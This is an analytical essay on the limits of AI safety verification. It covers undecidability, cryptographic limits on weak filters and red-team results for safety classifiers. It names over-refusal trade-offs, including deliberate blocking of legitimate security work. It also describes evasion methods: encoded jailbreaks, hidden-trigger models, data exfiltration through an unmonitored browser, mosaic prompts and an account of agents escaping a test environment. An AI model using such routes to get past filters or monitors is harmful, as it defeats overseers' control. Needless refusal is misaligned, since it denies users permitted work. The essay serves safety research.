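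The prohibitive rulebook can be perfect. If a program opens the safe, the number of steps it takes to do so is a certificate, and the gatekeeper checks it by running the program for that long. The permissive rulebook can't be perfect, for the following reason:

1. Take any program M and any input w. Write a new program that runs M on w without taking any outside action, and opens the safe if M stops.
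2. The new program is safe exactly when M never stops on w.
3. Suppose that a permissive rulebook had a certificate for every safe program and for no unsafe one. To confirm that M never stops on w, one could write the new program and search for its certificate.
4. This would confirm every case of running for ever and no false one, which is impossible.

Such programs can look ordinary. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A short program can check the even numbers in turn and open the safe if it finds an exception. Nobody knows whether this program is safe, because nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps, and it never opened the safe. A similar program that searched for a square of at least one million opened the safe at step 1,001.

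Two other rules are harder still, because no rulebook can certify all the compliant programs or all the violating ones. The confidentiality rule requires a program to publish the same sequence of values whether its secret is 0 or 1. If one run has published less than the other so far, it may have stopped, which would reveal the secret, or it may only be slower. The response rule requires an answer to every input. A program that has answered one input may fail to answer the next, and a program that has not yet answered may still do so.

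Pérez-Acle also proves which rules about visible behaviour avoid this problem. Compliance can always be confirmed only if a finite record of events can establish it and nothing the program does later can undo it. He therefore advises rule writers to require a visible act, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else. Such a rule is easier to certify partly because it guarantees less, since a program can still do harm after publishing the statement.

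### Over-refusal is the price of soundness

The theorem rules out a sound permissive rulebook that certifies every safe program. Any sound rulebook must omit infinitely many safe programs, because if it omitted only finitely many, a developer could add them as a list and obtain the rulebook that can't exist. The theorem doesn't imply that any unsafe program gets through. A sound rulebook certifies only safe programs, so a gatekeeper that runs only certified programs has full coverage. For example, "Admit a program if its text contains no instruction to open the safe" is a sound rule, and it admits infinitely many programs.

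The loss is smaller than this suggests, because every safe program has a twin that the simple text rule admits. The twin is made by replacing each instruction to open the safe with an instruction to stop. A safe program never reaches those instructions, so the twin behaves identically. The rule therefore rejects some safe programs but excludes no safe behaviour. Pérez-Acle treats rewriting a program as a different task from judging it as submitted. The replacement also depends on the forbidden act being one recognisable instruction, and no instruction in a programming language means "cause harm".

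The limit comes from computability, not from having finitely many rules. The single rule "never open the safe" describes the safe programs exactly, but no procedure can confirm every program that obeys it. An infinite set of rules has the same limit if a program can generate the rules one after another. Random choices don't help a gatekeeper that never admits an unsafe program.

### The program that asks about itself

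Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook omits. By a standard theorem, a program can obtain its own code, so one can write a program q with these instructions: "Search for a certificate in this rulebook that q is safe. If you find one, open the safe."

If the rulebook had such a certificate, q would find it and open the safe, and the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore has no certificate for q. So q searches forever and never opens the safe, which makes it a safe program that the rulebook does not certify.

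The program q is the rulebook's checking procedure plus a fixed amount of search code. A sound rulebook whose checker takes n bits therefore fails to certify some safe program of about n bits. This limit grows with the length of the checker, as in Chaitin's theorem. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters. In each case the extra code was about 940 characters, the checker issued no certificate, and q had not opened the safe after 100,000 steps.

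A developer can use the argument above to prove that q is safe, then add q to the rulebook. The same construction then yields a new program that the enlarged rulebook omits. Vassilev's comparison between guardrails and axioms fits this case, since each addition creates a new gap. But the gap is a safe program that the gatekeeper refuses, and this one only searches forever, so refusing it loses nothing useful.

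### What a time limit changes

Real systems stop programs that run too long. If the rule is only that a program must not open the safe within its first T steps, the gatekeeper can decide every case by running the program in isolation for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct method can be much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code, then opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". The verdict is therefore wrong whenever it arrives early enough for the program to act on it within T steps.

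He tried this on eight gatekeepers with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that ran each program for the whole limit was always right. Each of the other seven was wrong, at every limit, about the program written against it. One of them ran programs for half the limit. With a limit of 1,024 steps, it gave its verdict after 513, and the program opened the safe at step 515. Two others erred only by refusing programs that then did nothing, one because it refused everything and the other because it found the forbidden instruction in the text.

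A quick check of the code can therefore be faster than a full run only if it sometimes gives a wrong answer or no answer. Giving no answer is safe if the gatekeeper rejects every program it can't settle. The proof also requires a program that is large enough to contain the gatekeeper's code or has some other way to query it. A small program may not meet either condition if the gatekeeper has billions of parameters.

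Every real computer has finite memory, so in principle every question about its programs is decidable. But in the worst case, the computation needed for an exact check grows in proportion to the number of possible states, which doubles with every extra bit of memory.

### Lists between the obligatory and the permitted

A gatekeeper usually has to admit only the safe programs its users need, which Pérez-Acle calls obligatory. It can admit all of these and nothing forbidden, while giving a verdict on every program, exactly when some decidable set contains every obligatory program and no forbidden one. For example, if users need only programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise these by their form and refuse everything else. If the gatekeeper is allowed to leave some programs without a verdict for ever, the set only has to be confirmable.

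Two established mechanisms work like this:

- The eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system checks small programs that are to run inside the system's core. It admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones.
- With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it follows the rules. The gatekeeper only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. It turns away safe programs that arrive without a proof.

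The number of good programs such a list rejects depends on how crude the list is. Pérez-Acle measured this on complete collections of machines with three to five states. A list of machines that contain no forbidden operation admitted 71.9% of the safe three-state machines and 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. For confidentiality, a list of machines that publish nothing admitted 35.3% of the compliant three-state machines and 10.9% of the compliant five-state ones. Machines this small can be checked exactly, so these losses come from the crude lists and not from undecidability.

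The theorem about obligatory programs nearly restates the definition of "decidable", and it doesn't help anyone find the list. The developer has to specify which programs the agent needs and write them in a form that a checker can recognise, and no such list exists if the agent needs every safe program.

### 2.2 million random programs

To see how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 random programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. He then ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if it hadn't opened the safe by then.

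| Steps in the test | Unsafe programs that the test permits |
|---|---|
| 8 | from 0% of those with 4 instructions to 30.2% of those with 24 |
| 16 | up to 2.9% |
| 32 | up to 0.2% |
| 64 | two programs in total |
| 128 or more | none |

Half of the unsafe programs of any given length opened the safe within their first few steps. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical", meaning that someone has to design a program to exploit it.

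Running the confidentiality test for longer didn't remove its errors. Tests of 64 steps or more wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. Among the errors examined from two long tests, every rejected program published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so the two outputs had different lengths when the test stopped.

The conclusion is right for these programs, but agents don't write random sequences of instructions. The error counts also exclude programs whose true status he couldn't establish, and those are likely to include programs that misbehave very late. An attacker also doesn't need self-reference to get past a fixed test. One of his examples counts down from a chosen number d and opens the safe at step 2d + 3. With d = 2,047, it opens the safe at step 4,097, one step after his longest test of random programs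 ends.

These tests admit unsafe programs because running a program for a fixed number of steps doesn't prove it safe. They provide coverage in measure under the distribution of random programs, while a sound rulebook provides full coverage but refuses some safe programs. Refusals were also rare when he checked all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions in a simple language. His sound methods determined whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases and were never wrong.

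### Other arguments from the same theorems

Several other works from 2026 apply these theorems to AI, and their conclusions differ greatly in strength. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* locates the difficulty in an agent's tools. Its main example is an agent that runs a harmless program on the user's input and, if that program returns, runs a dangerous one. The agent's decisions are simple, but predicting whether it will act dangerously on a given input requires predicting whether the harmless program stops. Preventing the act is easier, since a gatekeeper that admits only listed tools would block the dangerous program when the agent requested it. *The Relativity of AGI* applies Rice's theorem to interactive agents in general.

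Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, turn from programs to text written by a language model. They show that if the model can produce any finite text, a filter can block all forbidden texts and pass all others if and only if a program can decide which texts the policy forbids. If no program can, every filter that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. This limit applies to policies about whether a text is true or what a program in it would do when run, but not to a list of banned phrases.

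Amer and colleagues acknowledge that exact filters exist for texts of limited length and that the theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. They also point out that over-refusal can itself be a safety problem, because a blocked text may contain a warning or a remedy.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, distinguish the claim that an exploit exists, which one working exploit proves, from the claim that a system is safe, which no finite number of failed attacks can prove because it covers every possible input. They show that a better AI system for proposing attacks doesn't change this. It may find exploits sooner, but if it stops after a set number of attempts, it will find nothing on infinitely many unsafe programs.

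They use this to explain the breach of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents combined vulnerabilities nobody knew about to get out through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access. The tests did fail to show the environment was safe, but undecidability isn't needed to explain why, because it concerns methods that must work for every program and OpenAI needed a guarantee for one system.

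Kang and Kim acknowledge that people can prove particular programs safe. The usual method is to find an invariant, a fact that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out a violation. Suppose a program starts a counter at 0, keeps adding 2 and opens the safe only if the counter is odd. The counter is always even, so the program never opens the safe, however long it runs. But the software that checks a proof may have faults. A release of Lean, the proof checker that Bhatt and colleagues used for the defence trilemma, fixed three such faults. An OpenAI agent had used one to "prove" a falsehood.

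Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the most sweeping claim, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He proves that, for a broad class of self-modifying systems, no program can decide in every case whether the next modification will preserve a safety property. He concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can be given lasting certification, but this doesn't follow. Suppose that each version of a system returns a fixed number, each modification adds 1 to it, and the only forbidden answer is 7. If the system starts at 8, it keeps changing for ever, and a one-line proof shows that it never returns 7. If it starts at 6, it returns 7 after one modification. The theorem rules out a program that decides the question for every starting system, but a developer needs the answer for only one.

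### When a language model meets the assumptions

A fixed neural network on its own doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. It performs a limited number of operations for each token and accepts inputs of limited length, so questions about its behaviour are decidable. Verifiers can compute exact answers to some of them. A chatbot whose replies have a maximum length is also finite.

A model that can write and run code is different. *Pandora's Toolbox* cites results that a language model connected to an external memory can carry out any computation. Pérez-Acle gives three conditions under which his unbounded theorems apply:

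- The agent submits code in a general-purpose language, with no fixed limit on how long it may run.
- The rule concerns what the code visibly does, not how its text looks.
- Evidence that a machine can check must support every verdict.

A coding agent with a time limit does not meet the first condition, so the time-bounded theorem applies to it instead. An exact check is possible but may take about as long as running the code. *Pandora's Toolbox* reports that with limits on context, values and time, deciding an agent's safety is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory. No known algorithm solves all such problems quickly.

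Guaranteeing that every program halts isn't enough to make its behaviour decidable. As Gumbau Mezquita describes it, a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues would restrict AI systems to finite designs that always halt. Pérez-Acle gives an example that shows why inputs must be limited too. On input n, a program runs a fixed second program for n steps and returns 1 if the second program has halted by then and 0 otherwise. The first program always halts, but it returns 0 on every input exactly when the second never halts, which no procedure can decide in general.

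A rule such as "don't harm anyone" doesn't specify any visible events, so a developer has to replace it with a checkable rule, as with certificates for language models. The replacement may leave out some kinds of harm.

### Checking actions instead of programs

A gatekeeper can also wait until a program is about to act and judge only that action. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor of this kind exists if and only if a program can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. For the rule "never open the safe", the monitor blocks the operation when the program attempts it, whatever the rest of the code does. The Goldbach program can therefore run for ever without anyone having to settle the conjecture.

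Alan McCann, of the company Mashin, builds a programming language around this idea. In *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026), programs can compute anything but can't act directly. They produce a description of each proposed action, such as an email with its recipient and text, and a separate component approves or refuses the action. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to that decision because the component examines a finite piece of data rather than a program.

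*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that checked every tool call by five Qwen language models against a formal policy before the call took effect. Without the monitor, the agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade. With it, they made none. A correct monitor guarantees this by design, so the more informative finding is that the agents' success at these tasks didn't change significantly when they received an explanation of each refusal.

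A monitor protects only the paths it covers. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes an agent whose outgoing emails pass through a filter. The agent puts confidential data into a web address and opens it in its browser, which the filter doesn't check. Even if the monitor sees every action, it may have to judge what an email means. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) lists irreversible effects and fallible judgements of this kind among the difficulties for such monitors. Enforcing a cap on payments takes only addition, but enforcing a ban on emailing personal information to strangers requires something that recognises personal information, and an email it wrongly allows can't be recalled.

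## Filters weaker than the model they guard: the argument from cryptography

A filter that judges what a text means needs a model to do it, and developers usually choose a small one because every check takes time and money. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used cryptography to prove that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model it guards can stop every harmful prompt and still admit ordinary ones. A later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds experiments.

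Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) told general readers that systems like ChatGPT "can never be completely safe". The theorems are narrower because they concern specially constructed models and filters with limited computing time or information.

### What the theorems state

The filter receives each prompt and either passes it to the model or rejects it. Its developers may train it on any data and test prompts on the model, but in use it has no access to the model's weights. It must accept nearly all prompts from some source of innocent ones, such as a program that imitates honest users.

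The innocent prompts must also vary a great deal. The theorem doesn't cover a bank's chatbot that accepts only 1,000 approved questions, because identifying one of them takes less than 10 bits of information.

Let t be roughly the number of steps, taken one after another, that the model can spend on each token. For any model and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are an altered model and an attacker's program with these properties:

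- On innocent prompts, the altered model almost always behaves exactly like the original.
- The attacker's program can hide any request from a given harmful set in a prompt, and the altered model answers the hidden request.
- No filter that takes far fewer than t^ε steps can tell these prompts from innocent ones with more than a slight advantage over guessing.

The constant ε lies between 0 and 1, but the theorem doesn't specify its value. If ε were 1/2 and t were a trillion, a filter would have to run in well under a million steps to count as "efficient".

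Ball and colleagues prove several variants in which the filter can be stronger if the attacker has more help. Cryptographers usually consider a computation feasible if it runs in "polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length.

| What the filter checks | What attacker and model share | Filters ruled out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | No secret | Much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
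| Prompts | A secret key | All that run in polynomial time | Functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Prompts | The model's public key | All that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption |
| Replies | No secret | All that run in polynomial time, even if slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Prompts, which it may also rewrite | A secret key | All that run in polynomial time | Watermarks that survive the rewriting |

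Like the defence trilemma, the theorem in the last row concerns wrappers, but it doesn't require them to be continuous. It covers only rewrites that some hidden watermark survives. No known watermark survives every rewrite, so the theorem doesn't exclude a filter that rewords prompts more thoroughly.

### Why a faster filter can miss what the model finds

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced time-lock puzzles in 1996 as a way to send messages "to the future". The puzzles are quick to set but slow to solve. The solver starts with a number r and takes t steps, each time squaring the current number and keeping the remainder after dividing by n. With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16.

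Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, but with these two primes, only the remainder of 1,024 after division by 6 × 10 matters. That remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a comparable shortcut that works without knowing the primes. Extra processors don't help much, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

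In the theorem, finding the hidden request requires solving a puzzle of this kind. The attacker can create the puzzle quickly, and the altered model has time to solve it, but the filter doesn't. Until someone solves the puzzle, the prompt is practically indistinguishable from an innocent one, so better training data wouldn't help the filter.

Adding more weak filters doesn't help either, because they all miss the same prompts. If their errors were independent, two filters that each miss a tenth of attacks would together miss only a hundredth. A group of filters with a rule for combining their outputs is itself a filter, so the theorem applies to the group if it stays within the time limit. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, that the limit is on sequential steps, so running many checks in parallel doesn't get round it. A chain of filters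 could solve the puzzle if each continued the previous one's calculation, but it would no longer be fast.

Developers can also save money by having a cheap filter send only suspicious prompts to a stronger one, but this fails here because the cheap filter can't distinguish prompts with hidden requests from ordinary ones. Sending a random 1% of prompts to the stronger filter would catch only about 1% of the hidden requests.

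The cryptographic limit differs from the rulebook theorem, which rules out a sound gatekeeper that certifies every safe program, however long the gatekeeper runs. A finite program can find every hidden request, because the altered model already contains a check for them. A filter could run the same check and always stop with the right answer, but it would need about as much time as the model. In the variants with a secret key, the check is fast, but the filter would need the key.

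### Does the theorem describe real models?

The cryptographic assumption is probably the safest part of the argument. Nobody has proved that repeated squaring can't be sped up, but cryptographers have relied on that assumption for decades. A large quantum computer could find the primes and use the shortcut. Work from 2025 builds time-lock puzzles on a different problem, learning with errors, which may resist quantum computers. It is less clear whether the filtering theorem carries over to these puzzles. Ball and colleagues say in the main text of their paper that it is easy to give a puzzle the random appearance the proof needs, but in an appendix they leave the extension to all time-lock puzzles as an open question.

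The altered model is a bigger problem because it searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle without being told to, and there is no reason to expect that of an honestly trained model. Marinov and Fitzgerald state that the theorem doesn't show that any given deployed model is vulnerable.

Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body that can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for every model. This is a good argument if the model's developer might have built in a secret trigger, but it matters much less to a developer protecting a model they trained themselves. In the 2025 version, they add that weaknesses that seemed contrived have turned out to be real before. In 2016, for example, an attacker used a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical to steal over $60 million through contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. But these precedents don't make it likely that any particular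 model has this weakness.

Ball and colleagues also claim more about resources than they prove. They conclude that filtering needs computing resources comparable to the model's, and that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. The theorem rules out only filters that run in fewer than t^ε steps. In the example with a trillion steps and ε = 1/2, it wouldn't rule out a filter a thousand times faster than the model.

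The proof depends on the number of steps computed in sequence, but the paper compares parameter counts, noting that Llama Guard 4, a safety filter from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters and that models like GPT-5 are much larger. The gap in sequential steps can be larger or smaller than the gap in parameters. Suppose a filter produces its output after one pass through 30 layers, while a model with 100 layers writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. The filter runs through 30 layers in sequence and the model runs through a million. Letting the filter reason at similar length would close most of this gap, even if the filter had far fewer parameters.

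Ball and colleagues ran the nearest thing to a practical test. They sent 1,097 known jailbreak prompts to two small filters. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through, and Google's ShieldGemma let 79% through. They then encoded the same prompts in each of five simple codes. Llama Guard 2 let between 66% and 88% through, depending on the code. ShieldGemma let between 87% and 92% through with four of the codes and 78% with the fifth, slightly less than without a code.

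However, the conversations that the filters judged also contained the decoded prompt in plain language, so the filters' mistakes can't be due to a lack of time for decoding. The experiment shows that these filters are easy to confuse, which is a different weakness from the one in the theorem.

Ball and colleagues also cite a 2025 follow-up in which Fairoze and colleagues used encoded requests to get past the safety training of models from Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral. This is better evidence that a capable model may act on a request that a weaker filter can't read. It still isn't an example of the theorem, because users asked these models to decode a text, whereas the theorem's prompts contain no visible sign of a code.

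### Hidden harm in replies

When the altered model finds a hidden request, it answers as the original model would have answered the same request made openly. If the original would have written readable instructions for a bomb, the altered model does too, and a filter on its replies may well recognise them. The theorem about prompts therefore doesn't rule out using a prompt filter and a reply filter together.

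The theorem about replies applies even to filters that run longer than the model, but its proof uses a specially constructed model and definition of harm. Under that definition, a reply is harmful because of something hidden in it, which may take an exponentially long calculation to find. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a harder case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. That worry is plausible, but the proof doesn't show that recognising such a plan is as hard as solving a puzzle.

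They add that the calculation can be shorter if the theorem only has to hold against faster filters. A user might then spend hours uncovering what a filter had to judge in seconds. They also conclude that acting on a reply is ultimately the only way to judge its harm. But in their construction, a long enough calculation reveals the harm without anyone acting on the reply.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already argued that a filter can't reliably judge replies by their meaning. For replies that contain programs, they rely on Rice's theorem, which they accept doesn't strictly apply when texts and computer memory are limited. They therefore give another proof for replies of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible encoding a user describes, and that a text is forbidden if its recipient can decode it into a forbidden one. The filter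 has no information about which encodings the recipient knows.

Suppose a filter forbids a certain recipe and allows "Good morning". Some reversible code swaps the two texts. A user who knows this code could turn "Good morning" back into the recipe, so the filter must forbid "Good morning" as well. The same argument works for every other text, so the filter must forbid everything or nothing.

The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on real filters. The user would already need the recipe to construct a code that swaps it with "Good morning". Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers usually don't know the forbidden text in advance and need a more general code. The output of such a code often looks like gibberish, which a filter can block. They also say that the strict result doesn't cover filters that check the prompt and the reply together, since the prompt may contain the instruction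 to encode.

Ball and colleagues removed one of the argument's limitations. In their theorem about replies, the model and the user don't need to share a secret code, because anyone who spends enough time can uncover the hidden content.

### Harmless parts that make a harmful whole

Glukhov and colleagues describe another problem, which remains even if a filter judges every text correctly. A user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. They call this a mosaic prompt. For example, ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, but its individual functions can be harmless, since backup software encrypts files too.

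None of the individual prompts has a harm score above the threshold, so the adversarial region can be empty while the user still obtains something harmful. A defence would have to score collections of conversations, which it can't do if the user spreads the requests over several accounts or companies.

The argument is strongest when the parts are hard to produce and easy to combine. If the parts are single letters, the user must already know the whole text, so they gain nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the risk has to be assessed case by case.

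They also show that a model restricted to two permitted replies could still leak a forbidden text one bit at a time, if it follows instructions well enough and no filter blocks the questions. Leaking a text of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each would take 8,000 questions. A filter on replies alone therefore cannot prevent every leak, but limiting the number of questions would slow the attack, and keeping a record of them might expose it.

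Pre-approved lists of prompts and replies avoid most of these problems, but they make the model much less useful. Someone would also still have to check how the replies combine, and a list of 1,000 replies has about 8 trillion combinations of five. Glukhov and colleagues' revised paper, *Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches* (2024), proposes filters that can give guarantees because they check a text's form instead of its meaning. A guarantee about form doesn't, in general, prevent harmless parts from combining into something harmful. The 2023 paper also recommends access controls, which keep untrusted text away from sensitive tools and data. These limit what an attack on a connected system can do, but not what a user does with the replies.

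### Ways round the limit on weak filters

A filter can refuse any prompt it can't read. This stops many attacks on ordinary models, because encoded text is easy to recognize, but it also blocks harmless encoded data. It fails against the theorem's prompts because they look like ordinary text.

Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a related method that Goldwasser and colleagues published for classifiers in 2020. The classifier abstains whenever two rules fit all the training examples but disagree about the new input. If the true rule belongs to a known class that isn't too complex, the method rarely abstains on ordinary inputs. On adversarial inputs, it nearly always either answers correctly or abstains. This is compatible with the filtering theorem, because a rule that recognises hidden requests would take too long for a fast filter to apply.

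Developers could also use a filter as strong as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald object that developers with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and that they would have to make sure the filter was safe. Neither objection shows that a strong filter would fail. A developer could train it only to judge prompts, and if it cost as much to run as the model, the total running cost would roughly double.

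Ball and colleagues raise similar objections to a proposal by Bengio and colleagues (2025) to guard powerful agents with a "Scientist AI", which explains the world but pursues no goals. But they also say that Bengio and colleagues accept that the guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. If the guard also has as much computing time as that system, Ball and colleagues' main theorem about prompts doesn't apply to it.

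The theorems also assume that the filter has no access to the model's internal state. The altered model has to recover the hidden request before answering it, so a monitor that reads that state could look for the request then, without solving the puzzle. Ball and colleagues argue that government auditors should have access to models' weights. Glukhov and colleagues caution that it could be hard to guarantee that methods based on internal states reliably detect harmful behaviour. A model built to deceive might, for instance, store the request in a form that the monitor can't detect.

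## Safety classifiers in use: what testing shows about coverage

The cryptographic limit concerns specially constructed models, so testing is needed to find out how well filters protect the models people actually use. Developers pay outsiders to attack their filters, and the UK government employs experts to do the same. These testers still find ways through, but against the best-defended systems they now need hours instead of minutes.

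### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt. The other updates its estimate of the reply's harm after each token the model writes, and stops the reply if the estimate passes a cut-off.

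The training data come from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed. The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes both allowed and forbidden prompts and replies. The developers add variety by having these translated, reworded and disguised, and they include harmless text from other sources to limit false alarms.

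Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, described its design to them, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours, though the true figure could be between about 3,200 and 7,400. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but nine contained such answers to more than six.

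The prototype did not achieve full coverage. At that level of detail, four reports contained answers to even the most resistant question, and more than 30 contained answers to the easiest. Sharma and colleagues think that many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because testers earned points with very long replies or with questions reworded to sound harmless.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. But the human testers had spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype. The paper's abstract gives the human results and the small increase in refusals together,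 although they come from different systems.

### What changed in the later versions

A follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), compared four systems. Paid testers looked for "high-risk" bypasses, defined as those that got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses that answered all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the first system |
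|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe that passes suspicious cases to a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers reported that the four complete bypasses of the first system took an average of 27 hours each, and that the one complete bypass of the second took 100 hours. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system and found only one high-risk bypass, after 30 hours.

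The zeros reflect only what testers in the paid programme found. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

One bypass is also too few to show that the last system is the hardest to break, though the evidence for lower costs is much stronger. If the last system were exactly as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk bypasses on average, and there would be a 12% chance of one or none.

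Most of the latest reduction in compute comes from the probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activations. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute, and it sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. Because the probe uses the model's internal state, the cryptographic theorem doesn't cover this design.

### Choosing the cut-off

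A classifier gives each text a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which the system refuses. This cut-off is separate from the harm threshold τ.

Suppose the classifier's scores for harmless texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful texts follow the same distribution shifted up to a mean of 3.

| Cut-off | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts refused |
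|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.003% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2.67 | 37% | 0.38% |
| 3.29 | 61% | 0.05% |

Lowering the cut-off from 1.5 to 0.5 removes nine-tenths of the misses but makes the classifier refuse more than four times as many harmless texts. No cut-off brings the misses to zero, because a normal distribution has no lowest value. Real scores may not follow normal distributions, but the same trade-off arises whenever some harmful texts score lower than some harmless ones.

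A better classifier separates the scores of harmless and harmful texts more widely. To refuse only 0.05% of harmless texts and miss only 5% of harmful ones, it would need the two groups' mean scores to be about 4.9 standard deviations apart. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and more training data generally caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% affects mostly innocent users if attacks are rare. That rate means 50 refusals per 100,000 prompts. If only one of the 100,000 prompts is harmful, at least 49 of the 50 refusals are mistakes.

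Developers still make this trade-off in 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" for cybersecurity than earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company accepts that this blocks benign work. It also deliberately blocks some activities that security professionals do legitimately, such as penetration testing, until it can better restrict access to people it trusts. According to its system card, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but it also refuses benign requests more often.

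OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Both improvements are possible at once if the new model is better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones.

A developer can also use different cut-offs for different users. OpenAI trained Astra so that its refusals can be made stricter for users flagged as potentially high-risk. In the example above, a developer could use a cut-off of 2 for most users and 0.5 for a flagged 1%. The system would then refuse about 2.6% of harmless texts, compared with 31% if the cut-off were 0.5 for everyone. It would miss 0.6% of harmful texts from flagged users, but 16% from unflagged attackers.

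Anthropic releases the same model with two levels of safeguards. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Vetting can provide information about users that a filter can't get from the text. Having two levels of safeguards also means that the classifiers don't protect every route to the model.

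### A million attempts

Suppose that each attempt to get past a defence succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N.

If a classifier has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1% over a thousand attempts, 63% over a million and 99% over 4.6 million. A developer who ran 100,000 random tests would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures. A small failure probability therefore offers little protection if attackers can try as often as they like.

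Account bans limit the number of attempts. If every failed attempt carries a 1% risk of a ban, an account lasts about 100 attempts and gives the attacker roughly one chance in 10,000 of succeeding before it is closed. The attacker then needs about 10,000 accounts for the same 63% chance. At $10 per account, that would cost about $100,000, whereas a million attempts from one account might have cost little more than computing time.

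Monitoring raises the risk of a ban and can reveal bypasses that the live filters missed. It can use slower, more accurate classifiers because nobody is waiting for a reply. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI lists offline detection as one of several layers of safeguards for Astra and says it has improved its safeguards' ability to use context from more than one conversation. Results have been mixed, however. Anthropic says in a Risk Report that it gave offline monitoring a lower priority because it hadn't found the results actionable enough.

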